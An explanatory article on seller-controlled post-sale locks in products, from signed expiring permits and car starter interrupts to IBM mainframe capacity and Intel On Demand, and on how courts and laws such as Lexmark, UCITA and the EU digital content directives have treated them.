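# Remotely revocable features in sold products and what buyers and courts have tolerated

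## How a seller keeps control after a sale

Post-sale control is any technical means by which a seller can change, limit or stop a product after selling it. Sellers have long tried to influence what buyers do with their goods, mostly through contracts and warranties, but enforcing these can mean a dispute with the buyer or hiring a lawyer. Software has made control easier because the maker of a tractor, printer or games console now writes the code inside it and often keeps a connection to it. Through that connection, the maker can add or remove features, or switch the machine off, years after the sale.

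Hoofnagle, Kesari and Perzanowski, in *The Tethered Economy* (2019), call products with a lasting link to their seller "tethered". The link benefits owners, for example through security fixes, but it also gives sellers choices that makers of unconnected products don't have. Shankar (2024), in *Tethered Durable Goods and Installed Base Degradation via Software Updates*, models a monopolist that releases a new version and can partly degrade, or fully retire, the units its customers already own.

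Buyers have accepted some of these controls and fought others for years. The issue now extends to artificial intelligence, because lawmakers and researchers have proposed similar controls for the chips that run AI models, and because many people run downloaded models on their own machines, where the developer has no such control.

### The working parts

Most post-sale controls start with a lock, which is a test in the device's hardware or firmware (the low-level software stored in a device to run its hardware). The device runs this test before it heats a seat or starts an engine, and proceeds only if the test passes. An owner who could load other firmware could leave the test out, so makers usually build the device to reject any firmware without their digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check.

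The lock relies on a record of what this particular owner may use. The record can be stored in the device (as a file or a set of switches in a chip), on the seller's server, or both.

The seller changes the record through a channel, usually the internet or a mobile connection, though a dealer's laptop connected by cable also works. Some locks have no such channel. For example, a printer cartridge chip that blocks refilling follows a rule the maker set at the factory, and nobody can change that rule later.

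The seller also chooses a fallback, which is what the device does when it cannot reach the seller. The device may keep working, slow down or drop some features, or stop. Buyers cannot tell which from the outside of the product, but the choice determines who bears the loss when a router breaks or the seller goes out of business.

A seller can also use the channel to disable a product on purpose. Nest, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, did this to the Revolv, a smart-home hub. VICE reported that Nest told owners the app would not open and the hub would not work after a software update on 15 May 2016.

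### A permit that lasts 30 days

Suppose a company sells small workshops a laser cutter with an ordinary control mechanism. The cutter runs only while it holds a valid permit, a small file that contains its serial number, the features the owner may use and an expiry date 30 days ahead. The company signs the file with its secret key, and the firmware checks the signature, serial number and date each time the cutter starts.

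The first permit arrives on day 0 and runs to day 30. From day 20, the cutter requests a new one from the company's server once a day. The server looks up the serial number, finds nothing recorded against it, and sends a permit good for another 30 days, to day 50. The owner doesn't notice. As long as the connection works, the cutter always has between 10 and 30 days left on its permit.

On day 35 the workshop's router fails, but the cutter keeps working. From day 40 its daily requests for a new permit go unanswered. On day 50 the permit expires and the fallback takes effect, which in this design disables the laser. The owner replaces the router on day 53, the cutter fetches a permit that runs to day 83, and work resumes. An outage shorter than ten days never stops this machine, one longer than thirty always does, and the effect of anything in between depends on when the outage began. Setting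 the clock back does not help the owner if the firmware stores the latest date it has recorded.

On day 60 the company decides to cut this owner off and marks the serial number on its server. The server rejects renewal requests from day 73 onwards, and the cutter keeps working until day 83. To stop it sooner, the company could also send a command that cancels the permit the next time the cutter connects. The owner could avoid that command by unplugging the network cable, but the cutter would still stop on day 83.

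The length of the permit therefore determines both how long an owner can keep using the product after the seller revokes access and how long an honest owner can use it without a connection. With a one-day permit, revocation would take effect within about a day, but every weekend without broadband would shut the workshop.

The company could instead have issued a permanent permit and kept only the power to cancel it. An owner who stayed offline could then keep using the cutter indefinitely. If the company went bankrupt and its servers shut down, every cutter would stop within 30 days under expiring permits but keep working under permanent ones. Researchers have proposed expiring permits for AI chips under the name "offline licensing".

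Each design contains a kill switch, a means of disabling a device remotely without its owner's agreement at the time. A new permit would make the cutter work again, so neither design bricks it, which would mean using software to make it permanently unusable.

### What sellers do with the control

Sellers have put this machinery to quite different uses, and the differences matter more to buyers than the engineering does.

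| What the seller does | What changes | Where it turns up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unlocks a feature for money (a paid unlock) | The record gains an entry; the feature was in the product all along | Processors, cars |
| Stops the product for non-payment | The permit lapses, or a stop command goes out, until the customer pays | Financed cars, leased equipment |
| Withholds repair (a repair lock) | Nothing, until a part fails; then the machine rejects the repair until a tool held by the maker or its dealers approves it | Tractors |
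| Deletes | A file disappears from the owner's device or account | E-books |
| Removes a function by update | New firmware without the function replaces the old | Consoles, printers |
| Bans | Only the seller's own server, which turns away a device or an account | Consoles |
| Stops by location | Permission to run comes to depend on where the machine is | Machinery moved abroad, AI chips |

A paid unlock leaves the buyer with at least as much as on the day of purchase, whereas deletion and removal by update leave the buyer with less. A ban is harder to classify because the hardware is untouched, but a console that cannot go online may be worth much less to its owner. The legal term for disabling a product over non-payment is electronic self-help, because the lender acts without a court order.

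### Sale, licence and exhaustion

Whether a seller may do these things depends partly on what the buyer bought. A sale transfers ownership, while a licence gives permission to use, on stated terms, something that still belongs to someone else. Hugh Beale (2021) observes in *Digital Content Directive And Rules For Contracts On Continuous Supply* that ownership of digital content very seldom passes and that the consumer normally gets only a right to use it. The buyer of a tractor or a phone owns the hardware but has only a licence for the code.

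A rule called exhaustion protects the hardware's owner by ending a patent or copyright holder's control over a particular item once the holder sells it. The leading modern authority is the US Supreme Court's *Impression Products v. Lexmark International* (2017). Lexmark sold its printer toner cartridges on two sets of terms. Customers could pay full price and do as they liked with the cartridge, or take roughly 20 per cent off and sign a contract to use it once and give the empty only to Lexmark. A microchip on the discounted cartridges blocked reuse after the toner ran out. Other firms, known as remanufacturers, acquired the empties, bypassed the chip, refilled the cartridges and sold them for less than new ones. Lexmark had no contract with these firms, so in 2010 it sued them for patent infringement.

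The Supreme Court rejected Lexmark's argument and held that its patent rights in a cartridge ended when it sold the cartridge, however clear the contract. This rule, called exhaustion, limits what a patent covers, so a seller cannot avoid it by contract. Lexmark's argument had some merit, because a seller who can restrict use can charge different prices for different uses. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, had also supported such restrictions for 25 years. Ronald Mann's *Opinion analysis* highlights the Court's example of a shop that restores and sells used cars, which can operate because it is free to repair and resell any car whose owner brings it in. Ruth Bader Ginsburg was the only dissenter among the eight justices who took part, and she disagreed only with the holding that a sale abroad also ends patent rights.

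The decision left Lexmark with whatever contract claims it had against the customers who signed, and it did not require Lexmark to remove the chip. Exhaustion removes one ground on which a seller can sue, but that does little for an owner whose machine will not run. Hoofnagle and colleagues see this as the general problem with tethered goods, because once software enforces the seller's restrictions, the buyer's legal rights may in practice vanish.

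Exhaustion also does not easily reach the software inside a product. Copyright's version of exhaustion, the first sale doctrine, lets the owner of a lawful copy resell or otherwise dispose of that copy. The doctrine protects only owners, and makers say they license their software rather than sell it. In *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), a US appeals court accepted that position for software on discs because Autodesk's terms called the deal a licence, heavily restricted transfers, and limited how the software could be used. Makers of machines write similar terms for embedded code.

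The Lexmark ruling gives sellers less support than it might seem to. The Court wrote that "a license is not about passing title to a product", but it was discussing patent holders who permit other companies to make and sell their inventions. It did not decide the separate question of software that comes installed in a machine someone has bought.

### Small print and silence

A contract can reserve almost any power for the seller, so lawmakers have limited what standard contracts can do. Under the EU's *Unfair Contract Terms Directive* of 1993, a term that consumers had no chance to negotiate does not bind them if, contrary to good faith, it tips the contract heavily against them. The directive's annex of suspect terms includes one that lets the seller alter the product without a valid reason. Traders must also write terms in plain and intelligible language, and Beale notes that the EU's Court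 of Justice has taken this to require a very high degree of transparency. American buyers mostly depend on unconscionability, a doctrine that lets a judge refuse to enforce a grossly one-sided term.

A seller can also break the law by leaving out information. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, treats an omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable buyer and the missing fact is material, meaning that it would probably affect the decision to buy. EU law has a similar rule on misleading omissions. A seller's ability to disable the product remotely, or its plan to close the server the product depends on, is plausibly material. Aaron Perzanowski, who writes on tethering, proposes that sellers routinely state a device's expected lifetime. In a summary published by Case Western Reserve University, he notes that a key lock might last 50 years, while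 buyers have no idea how long a smart lock will last. Some owners have sued over harmful updates as a form of computer intrusion.

### The European rules on changes after supply

*Directive (EU) 2019/770 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) covers digital content and services sold to consumers, such as games, e-books and cloud storage, and has applied since January 2022. Under Article 19, a trader who supplies such content over a period of time may change it beyond what upkeep requires only if the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason, the consumer pays nothing extra, and the trader explains the change clearly. If the change does more than minor harm to the consumer's use, the trader must also give reasonable notice in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. The consumer then has 30 days to end the contract free of charge, but loses that right if the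 trader lets them keep the old version, in good order, at no extra cost.

Beale argues that a "valid reason" could be as little as meeting operational requirements. The option of keeping the old version also protects buyers less than it seems to, since most people cannot tell in advance whether a change will trouble them, and someone who accepts it and regrets it has no right to go back. Beale adds that a trader who bundles an unnecessary change with a necessary update, so that buyers cannot take one without the other, might be committing an unfair commercial practice.

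Physical products with software inside fall under separate rules in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/771* (2019). It covers "goods with digital elements", which cannot perform their functions without the software or online service built into them or connected to them, such as a smart watch that needs a phone app. The product, including its software, must have the features that are normal for its type and that the buyer can reasonably expect, taking advertising into account. A seller who wants to deliver less must tell the consumer specifically what is missing and get their express and separate acceptance at the time of the contract. The seller must also ensure that the consumer receives the updates needed to keep the product up to that standard for as long as the consumer may reasonably expect. If the product falls short, the consumer can ask for repair or replacement and, failing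 that, a lower price or an end to the contract.

On paper this is stricter than Article 19. Karin Sein (2021), in *The Applicability of the Digital Content Directive and Sales of Goods Directive*, notes that Article 19 does not apply to such goods, so the seller owes updates but has no right to make other modifications unless national law allows it.

This protection has gaps. The buyer's claim is against the shop, which often has no control over the maker's software. The basic liability rule covers faults that existed at delivery and appear within two years, so it is poorly suited to a function that worked until an update removed it. Sellers can also exclude the software from the sale by express agreement, as with a phone sold without an operating system, and Sein concludes that the rules give them a clear incentive to do so. If that software is free and open source, the consumer may have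 no remedy under either directive. Both directives protect only consumers, so a farmer who buys a tractor for the farm, or a company that buys processors, must rely on the contract and any protection national law adds.

### Three questions for each case

Much of this law depends on what the buyer knew and agreed to, and some of it on how much the buyer lost. That suggests three questions about any product with a post-sale control. What did the seller tell the buyer before the sale? What did the seller take away, and was it for the benefit of the seller, the owner, or someone else, such as a lender or the public? How did buyers, courts and regulators respond? Buyers' responses matter too, because a lawful control can still drive customers to another maker.

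## Equipment switched off for non-payment

By 1986, American suppliers of business software were disabling the software of customers who had not paid. Some dialled into the customer's computer over a phone line, and others planted code that disabled the software on a set date. Several of these disputes reached the courts, which had to decide whether an unpaid supplier could do this without first going to court. Lenders later fitted similar devices to cars bought on credit.

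### Two customers who lost their software

*American Computer v. Jack Farrell Implement Co* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 1991) concerned a farm machinery dealer, Farrell, that kept its accounts and stock records on software from ADP, a large data-processing company. Under the licence, ADP kept full ownership of the software and could cancel if Farrell defaulted. Farrell fell well behind on its fees. On 30 June 1987 ADP warned that it would end all service on 8 July unless it received payment, and on 8 July it switched the software off. Farrell then paid. ADP said it promptly restored the software, but Farrell said the system never came back. ADP also claimed that Farrell later disconnected its modem and kept using the software without paying.

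The case began when a leasing company tied to ADP sued Farrell and another dealer, Boerboom, for unpaid rent on the computers themselves. The dealers responded with claims against everyone involved. Farrell accused ADP of extortion, trespass, nuisance and unlawful access to its data, and the judge dismissed all of these claims before trial. The extortion claim failed because extortion requires a wrongful act or threat, and ADP "had a legal right to deactivate" the software under the licence. The trespass claim relied on a Minnesota statute that covered timber, hay and other products of the soil, and the nuisance claim required an injury connected to land. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, affirmed in 1992.

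Both dealers also complained that ADP's system worked badly. The judge left that question open and let their claims for breach of contract and express warranty proceed, although the contract ruled out compensation for lost business. In the meantime, Farrell owed the leasing company $33,020.46 and Boerboom owed it $20,855.42, because their leases required them to pay rent even if the machines were faulty.

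A Missouri supplier did much worse in *Clayton X-Ray v. Professional Systems* (1991). Clayton X-Ray, which sold X-ray machines and film to doctors and hospitals, signed an "Agreement to Purchase" for a $42,800 computer system from Professional Systems Corporation (PSC). The software was full of bugs. A PSC employee spent 1,100 hours at Clayton trying to fix them, and PSC later came back to work on another 119. Clayton withheld the last $10,000.

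In 1986 PSC's president told an employee to take a disk to Clayton, say that it contained program changes, and load a lock set to take effect on 31 October. On that day Clayton lost access to its business records, and its screen showed a message to call PSC about the bill. Clayton got its files back fairly quickly only because it found a former PSC employee who could undo the lock.

The jury awarded Clayton $60,000 for breach of warranty. For the lock, it added $1,050 in actual damages and $10,000 in punitive damages on a claim of conversion (wrongly taking control of someone else's property). PSC recovered the $10,000 it was owed, leaving Clayton a net award of $61,050. The Missouri Court of Appeals affirmed the full judgment, holding that PSC had no legal right to lock the system, "or any colorable legal right" (not even a plausible one).

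A federal court in Oklahoma had reached a similar view earlier, in *Franks & Son v. Information Solutions* (1988). The supplier had built a "drop-dead" device into the software without mentioning it in the contract or telling the customer. The court granted an injunction against using it, reasoning that enforcing the contract that way would be unconscionable.

### How far contract and notice explain the results

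The contract seems to explain most of the difference. The Minnesota judge based ADP's right to act on the licence agreement and mentioned the warning only as part of the facts. Farrell claimed that the software never came back, but the judge treated this as irrelevant because ADP was entitled to switch it off. Neither PSC nor the supplier in *Franks* had a contract clause giving it that right.

These cases don't separate the effect of notice from the effect of a clause, because the supplier with a clause also gave a warning and the suppliers without a clause hid the lock. *Clayton* does suggest that deceit increases what a supplier has to pay for a shut-off. The jury put Clayton's loss from the lock at about $1,000 and awarded nearly ten times as much in punitive damages, and the appeals court upheld that award largely because of the trick with the disk.

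Other differences between the cases could also have mattered. Clayton had bought its system, whereas Farrell had only licensed its software, a distinction that already favoured ADP. Clayton put a simple property claim to a jury, while Farrell argued before a judge under statutes that fit its case poorly. Software quality doesn't explain much, because both customers complained that their systems did not work.

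The main problem with electronic self-help is that it lets the supplier settle a payment dispute in its own favour, at least until a court hears the case. A customer who withholds payment may simply be short of money, but may also have a good claim that the product is defective. Few customers can wait for a hearing if their accounts are stored on the disabled machine.

In October 1990, the software firm Logisticon dialled in and disabled warehouse software it had supplied to the cosmetics company Revlon. Revlon was unhappy with the software and had withheld part of the first payment and cancelled the rest of the contract (Gitter, 1993, *Self-Help Remedies for Software Vendors*). Logisticon told Revlon that its data was safe and that payment would restore service. Revlon's two main distribution centres closed for three days, which delayed $20 million of deliveries. Revlon sued, but the companies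 settled on undisclosed terms, so no court ruled on whether Logisticon had acted lawfully.

### The secured lender's right to disable equipment

When a borrower defaults on a loan secured on goods, section 9-609 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every US state has enacted in some form, lets the lender take the goods or, if they are equipment, leave them in place and disable them. The lender needs no court order as long as it avoids a "breach of the peace". Software suppliers often lack this statutory right.

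Legislators wrote section 9-503, the older version of this rule, long before remote control was common, and its limit on breaching the peace was meant to prevent violence. A creditor may not threaten the debtor or break into locked premises, and must stop if the debtor objects. Gitter likens a software supplier that gets into a customer's computer without a valid access code to a creditor who breaks down a locked door. But most suppliers have a valid code, because the customer gave them one for support work. The closest precedent for them is a nineteenth-century case in which creditors posed as piano tuners to get into a house and repossess the piano, and the court let the creditors keep it.

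Gitter concluded that customers would struggle to argue that a remote shut-off breaches the peace, because the parties never meet and violence is unlikely. This leaves borrowers with less protection than in a physical repossession, because they have no chance to object before the shut-off, whereas a borrower who sees a repossession crew in the driveway can object and the crew must leave.

Gitter thought customers had a better argument under federal computer-crime law, which prohibits people from exceeding the access they have been given. A supplier given a password for testing software might break that law by using the password to disable the software. But the Minnesota judge had rejected a similar argument from Farrell because the contract authorised ADP's access.

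Compensation is also limited. Traditionally, a debtor could not recover earnings lost because of a repossession, on the reasoning that the debtor caused the loss by not paying. That reasoning made more sense when a shop that missed a payment lost one machine. In the Revlon case, a dispute that began over part of a single instalment held up deliveries worth $20 million.

Section 9-609 lets a lender disable equipment, which the code defines to exclude goods bought mainly for personal or family use. The section therefore covers a bakery's oven or a contractor's van, but does not clearly cover a family car. Car lenders mostly rely on a signed agreement instead.

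### A statute that only two states adopted

In the 1990s, a national body that drafts model state laws worked on Article 2B, a proposed addition to the Uniform Commercial Code that would set rules for software contracts, including rules on self-help. Cohen (1998), in *Copyright and the Jurisprudence of Self-Help*, argued that the draft would allow "an unprecedented degree of intrusion into private homes and offices" and had no sound theory behind it. The American Law Institute, which shares responsibility for the code, withdrew from the project. The drafters continued alone and renamed it the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA).

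Section 816 of the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA) restricted electronic self-help, such as a licensor shutting off a customer's software remotely. The customer had to agree separately to a term allowing it. The licensor then had to give 15 days' notice, describe the alleged breach and name someone the customer could contact. It could not shut off the software if it had reason to know that doing so would seriously harm public health or safety. McDonald (2000) explained in *Protecting Your Corporate Client Against the Pitfalls of UCITA* that a customer could use the 15 days to seek an injunction. A customer who told the licensor in good faith what losses a shut-off would cause could also be entitled to recover those losses later, even if the contract excluded them. Wiggin's *The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act*, a law firm's overview, notes that the parties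 could not waive these conditions.

These terms were stricter than the law applied in *Farrell*. ADP won that case, but its eight days' notice would have broken the 15-day rule.

Critics still saw section 816 as permitting self-help, which they wanted to ban. The drafters first prohibited self-help for mass-market software, and in 2002 they prohibited it altogether. But they had also included a separate rule on "electronic regulation of performance", covering software that stops by itself, for example when its term runs out. Opponents feared that suppliers would use this rule to get around the restrictions, since a permit that lapses, like the laser cutter's, stops a customer just as a shutdown command does.

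Only Virginia and Maryland passed UCITA, according to the University of Richmond's *Software Contracting* (2016). Self-help was only one reason other states did not. Opponents, including the attorneys general of 25 states, argued that the act would take away rights that customers already had under ordinary sales law. The American Law Institute's withdrawal had also weakened the project. The act's supporters were mainly software and hardware vendors, along with some lenders and at least one carmaker, which made it look like a law written for sellers. Some states went further, such as Iowa, which passed a law to protect its residents from contracts that tried to apply another state's UCITA.

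UCITA's defeat left customers in most states without a 15-day rule for software, and a supplier with a well-drafted clause is in roughly the position ADP was in. Connecticut is an exception for secured loans. Its version of section 9-609 follows UCITA's approach, so the borrower must agree separately to electronic self-help and then receive 15 days' notice.

### Cars that will not start

Car lenders use electronic self-help on a far larger scale, mostly with borrowers who have poor credit. An installer wires a small device, called a starter interrupt, into the car's starter circuit. Some early versions had a keypad, and the borrower received a new code with each payment. Newer ones have a mobile connection and often a satellite locator. Around the due date, the device may beep to remind the borrower. If the payment still doesn't arrive, the lender sends a command that makes the device break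 the circuit, and the engine won't start the next time the driver tries it. After the borrower pays, the lender sends another command to let the car start again.

In *Miss a Payment? Good Luck Moving That Car* (New York Times, 2014), Michael Corkery and Jessica Silver-Greenberg reported that lenders had put starter interrupt devices in about two million vehicles. The figure is old and covers only the United States, but it shows that the practice was already routine in subprime lending by 2014. They described a Las Vegas mother who could not drive her feverish daughter to hospital because the lender had disabled her van when she was three days late on a payment. Some borrowers also told them that their cars had shut off while the engine was running, which a starter interrupt is not supposed to do.

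Lenders argue that the devices let them lend to people they would otherwise turn away, and some experimental evidence supports them. *Digital Collateral* (Paul Gertler, Brett Green and Catherine Wolfram, 2024) studied school-fee loans in Uganda secured on the borrower's home solar system, which the lender could lock remotely. The lock cut defaults by 19 percentage points, and the paper attributes about two-thirds of that to borrowers having a stronger reason to repay. Access to the loans also raised school enrolment. I would be cautious about applying this to American cars, though, because a worker who cannot drive may lose the wages needed to repay the loan, while a household that loses its lights for a week is inconvenienced.

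Lenders also sometimes disable cars by mistake. In August 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer lending, sued USASF Servicing, which collected loans for a chain of used-car dealers. The Bureau alleged that the company had wrongly disabled cars at least 7,500 times and wrongly set off warning tones more than 71,000 times, in many cases when the borrower was not in default or was already in touch with the company about a payment. Unlike a software customer such as Clayton, a borrower stranded in a car park usually can't afford to hire someone to undo the lock and then sue, and will often just pay. The Bureau sharply cut its enforcement work in 2025, leaving more of it to the states.

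California has some of the most detailed rules, though they cover only "buy-here-pay-here" dealers, who sell cars and lend the money themselves. The dealer must disclose the device in writing at the time of sale. The dealer must also warn the buyer 10 days before using it, or five days on contracts with weekly payments, and again at least 48 hours before the shut-off. In an emergency, the buyer must be able to start the disabled car for at least 24 hours. Nevada and New Jersey have similar laws, and New York requires written notice before a lender disables a car. Rules like California's would have given the Las Vegas mother time to find the money and let her drive to the hospital even if she could not pay.

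## Processors sold with features locked

Computer makers sometimes ship a machine with working parts switched off and charge the customer to turn them on. IBM has sold mainframes to businesses this way for decades with little protest. Intel has tried it twice with its processors and met criticism both times. It dropped the first scheme within about a year and seems to have dropped the second too.

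### Spare processors in IBM mainframes

Mainframes are the large computers that banks, insurers and airlines use to process huge numbers of transactions. IBM often installs more processors in them than the customer has bought and leaves the spares inactive. *IBM System z Capacity on Demand Funktionen*, an IBM slide deck by Necker (2012), explains that the spare processors are physically present when the machine starts, so IBM's firmware can activate them later. IBM calls this Capacity on Demand, and IBM (2004) described a temporary version in a draft technical guide to its zSeries 990.

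The lock is a firmware setting that limits how much of its hardware the machine can use. To change it, the customer buys an upgrade record, a small file made for that machine. According to IBM's *Capacity on Demand User's Guide* (2025), the customer signs the contracts, orders the record on IBM's website, downloads it to the mainframe's control computer, and installs it. The customer can do all this in advance and activate the record when it needs the extra power. The machine keeps running throughout, although some software needs a restart before it can use the new capacity.

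| Upgrade | What the customer pays | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permanent | One fee, due when the customer downloads the record | No expiry |
| On/Off, billed afterwards | A charge for each 24 hours of use, and nothing for holding the record | Up to 180 days from the order, renewable |
| On/Off, prepaid | Tokens, which the machine uses up each day the capacity is active | Until the tokens run out or the record expires |
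| Capacity Backup, for emergencies | One fee, due when the customer downloads the record | 90 days once activated, plus separate 10-day tests |

Suppose a retailer has bought 18 processors but keeps only 15 active. Before Christmas it installs an On/Off record that allows 15 per cent more capacity than it has bought, which on IBM's z17 takes it up to 21 processors. IBM makes no hardware charge for turning on the 16th, 17th and 18th, because the retailer already owns that capacity, but it charges by the day for the other three. Unless the retailer orders an extension or turns on automatic renewal, the machine switches off all six at midnight GMT on the record's expiry date and continues with 15.

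Only the temporary capacity expires, so a customer whose connection to IBM fails keeps the processors it has bought, unlike the owner of the laser cutter, whose whole machine stops when its permit runs out. The mainframe logs each change to its configuration and normally sends the log to IBM within 24 hours so that IBM can work out the bill. Some customers' security rules forbid such connections, and IBM sells them a separate feature that lets them use On/Off capacity without one.

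### Why businesses accept it

Mainframe customers sign an agreement before IBM enables extra capacity, know when temporary capacity will expire, and never drop below the capacity they have chosen to keep active. They can also add a processor by software, with no delivery or installation. A bank that needs a second site in case of fire can keep a small mainframe there and pay for the right to expand it in an emergency, instead of buying a second full-size machine that would mostly sit idle.

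Some customers switch off capacity they own, as the retailer did. Many mainframe software licences cost more on a more powerful machine, so a customer can reduce its software bill by running fewer processors.

The terms still favour IBM in places. An owner who sells the mainframe must first delete all its temporary records so the next owner doesn't inherit them. When IBM stops marketing a model, customers typically lose the right to use On/Off capacity billed after use, though they usually keep prepaid upgrades.

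Customers may also accept the locks partly because they depend on IBM. Companies have written decades of software for its mainframes, and moving it elsewhere is slow and risky. NEON Enterprise Software, a small Texas company that sued IBM, wrote in its complaint, "Customers that had an alternative would tell IBM to pound sand" (quoted in eWeek's *Neon Amends IBM Mainframe Complaint*).

### NEON v. IBM

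The dispute was about a different kind of limit, on which work customers could run on a processor. IBM sells "specialty engines" for its mainframes that are cheaper than its general processors and meant for particular kinds of work, such as some database processing. According to eWeek's *IBM Strikes Back at Neon*, work on these engines is also exempt from the usual software usage fees. IBM said its contracts let customers run only certain work on the engines.

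In June 2009 NEON released zPrime, software that moved ordinary mainframe work onto the specialty engines. NEON advertised savings of 20 per cent or more on annual mainframe hardware and software costs. IBM warned customers that using zPrime would break their contracts and that it might sue them. In December NEON sued IBM in federal court in Texas. The Register had expected IBM to sue first (*Neon sues IBM over 'anticompetitive' mainframe tactics*, 2009).

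NEON argued that IBM had sold the engines without limits on their use and was trying to add them afterwards, at a cost to customers of more than a billion dollars. NEON's chief executive, Lacy Edwards, said lawyers had reviewed IBM's contracts and found nothing that ruled out zPrime. IBM countersued in January 2010. In its filing, quoted by Courthouse News, IBM compared NEON to a technician who takes a fee to rig a cable box so that the owner gets premium channels free.

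Comparing zPrime's users to cable customers who watch a film channel without paying for it assumes IBM was right about the contracts, since zPrime's users had paid for the engines they were using. But IBM had priced the engines low on the understanding that they would do limited work. If customers could run anything on them, IBM would probably have raised the price or stopped selling them, and customers who used them as intended would have lost out. Lexmark made much the same argument for its discounted toner cartridges.

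No court decided the dispute over the engines. The closest was an order on a narrower point, issued on 24 May 2011 by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas in *Neon Enterprise Software, LLC v. International Business Machines Corporation*. NEON had signed IBM's standard customer agreement, which forbids "reverse assembly" (turning IBM's program code back into a readable form to see how it works). NEON claimed that federal copyright law allowed this whatever the contract said. Magistrate Judge Andrew Austin disagreed, reasoning that IBM was enforcing a promise NEON had made and that copyright law does not cancel such promises.

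The judge also rejected NEON's complaint that IBM had imposed its terms on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. A single mainframe processor cost $700,000, and the judge saw no public policy that would "bail Neon or IBM out of a bargain they may now regret". Judges are much more willing to protect consumers who never read the terms.

NEON's position got worse the next day, at a hearing on IBM's claim that NEON had destroyed or hidden evidence. A later order by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas described evidence that NEON employees had admitted to reverse-assembling IBM's code, hiding the evidence and lying about it under oath. The companies settled before the judge ruled on IBM's claim.

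On 31 May 2011, NEON and IBM proposed a permanent injunction, and the judge signed it the same day. *Neon Pulls Disputed Software, Ends Suit Against IBM* (Vanderford, 2011) reported that NEON had to withdraw zPrime, ask customers to destroy their copies, and eventually give IBM its source code. Neither company paid the other. NEON's announcement, reproduced in *NEON Settles Mainframe Software Lawsuit with IBM* (Taft, 2011), described the outcome as a court ruling that only work IBM had expressly authorised could run on specialty engines. But the two companies had written the text the judge signed. The injunction bound NEON and, according to IBM (2022) in a later lawsuit, several of its executives, but it is weak evidence of how a judge would have read the customers' contracts after hearing both sides.

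IBM then asked to use documents from the case, including NEON's customer list, to collect fees from companies that had run zPrime. NEON objected that IBM could audit its customers instead, and that handing over confidential information might expose NEON to lawsuits. The judge let IBM staff use the list, expert reports and the zPrime code, but only to collect the charges. Businesses that had bought zPrime to save money could therefore be billed by IBM for work they had run with it.

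### Intel's $50 unlock

In 2010, Intel tried selling a locked processor to ordinary consumers, a cheap desktop chip called the Pentium G6951. Reports often name the G6950 instead, a nearly identical and better-known chip. Through the Intel Upgrade Service, buyers could pay $50 for a code and enter it in an Intel program to turn on extra cache (fast memory inside the processor) and hyper-threading, which lets each core work on two tasks at once.

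Buyers who ignored Intel's $50 offer still had a normal budget chip, but many people were angry because the money bought no new hardware. Intel extended the scheme to a few more chips in 2011 and ended it soon afterwards.

### Writing a licence to a Xeon chip

Intel aimed its second attempt at businesses. Intel On Demand, first called Software Defined Silicon, covered the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable, its server processors. HPCwire reported at the launch in January 2023 that 36 of the 52 fourth-generation chips supported it, and that they cost between $624 and $10,710. Intel had already tried the model with some customers on the two previous generations.

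The locked features were mostly accelerators, circuits that do one common job faster than the processor's general-purpose cores. QuickAssist handles encryption and compression, the Data Streaming Accelerator moves data, the In-Memory Analytics Accelerator speeds up database queries, and the Dynamic Load Balancer shares work between cores. Buyers could also raise the limit on protected memory to as much as 512 GB for Software Guard Extensions, which keep a program's data encrypted and hidden from the rest of the system. On fifth-generation chips, Intel added software for combining several storage drives.

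A buyer could have a feature activated in the factory or buy it later. Lenovo's *Using Intel on Demand* (2024) sets out the later route for its servers:

1. The customer orders the feature and receives an authorisation code by email.
2. An administrator reads the processor's unique serial number, known as the PPIN, from the server.
3. The administrator enters the code, the server's details and the PPIN on Lenovo's website, which produces an activation key for that one processor.
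4. The administrator loads the key through the server's management software.
5. The feature starts working after the server has been switched off and on again.

All the processors in a server had to have the same features, so the owner of a two-processor machine needed a key for each. Lenovo also asked customers to send back a report of what was active on each chip, but this was optional.

The processor checks licences in a similar way to the signed permits described earlier. The server first writes a certificate to the processor's permanent memory, and the processor uses it to check that the licence is genuine. The licence contains an identifier, the PPIN and a list of the features to turn on. A licence copied to a different processor fails because the PPIN doesn't match. The processor also limits the number of failed attempts per power cycle, which makes guessing impractical.

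Intel offered one-time licences, which turned a feature on for a single payment, and metered licences, for which customers paid by use. The chip kept a running count for each metered feature, normally in seconds, and another of how long the processor had been powered up. Other software could verify that the readings came from genuine Intel hardware. Intel sold metered licences through companies such as HPE, Lenovo and the hosting firm phoenixNAP, which offered pay-per-use servers. Phoronix's *Intel On Demand Driver Ready To Activate Your Licensed CPU Features* reported that support for reading the meters was due in version 6.2 of Linux, the operating system most servers run.

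### Whether Intel could take a feature back

Intel's published design shows no way to cancel a one-time licence remotely. The technical documents that Intel (2022) published for programmers list commands for adding a certificate, adding a licence, and reading the licences and meters, but none for deleting a licence. The chip's count of its licences only goes up. Each licence has a marker showing whether it is valid, so the firmware might be able to invalidate one, although the documents describe no procedure for this.

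Lenovo's instructions for replacing a faulty processor support the same conclusion. The customer enters the serial numbers of the old and new chips and gets a key for the new one, but no step removes the licence from the old one. Intel also had no direct connection to the chip. The customer's administrator had to load each key, so a server without internet access could keep using a feature already unlocked.

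Metered licences gave the seller more power, because the customer owed money for as long as it used the feature. But that power seems to have come from the contract and the bill. The published format has counters but no expiry date, so it lacks the automatic shut-off in IBM's temporary records. By this measure, Intel's one-time licence left the buyer with more control than IBM's temporary capacity did.

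### Intel's case and the objections

Intel mainly argued that customers should not pay for features they might never use. Ronak Singhal, a senior fellow at the company, told reporters that software often takes a long time to support new accelerators, so a buyer may not know at first whether they will be useful. Lisa Spelman, who ran the Xeon business, described On Demand as a flexible new business model in line with how people buy other products, including cars. Intel also said it lowered the chip's price before the customer put the server to work.

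The main objection was that customers had already paid for the accelerators, which Intel had built into the processors, so the extra fee seemed to be a second charge for the same thing. TechInsights' *It's On Demand and Nobody Asked for It* compared the fee with BMW charging drivers to use heated seats already fitted in their cars.

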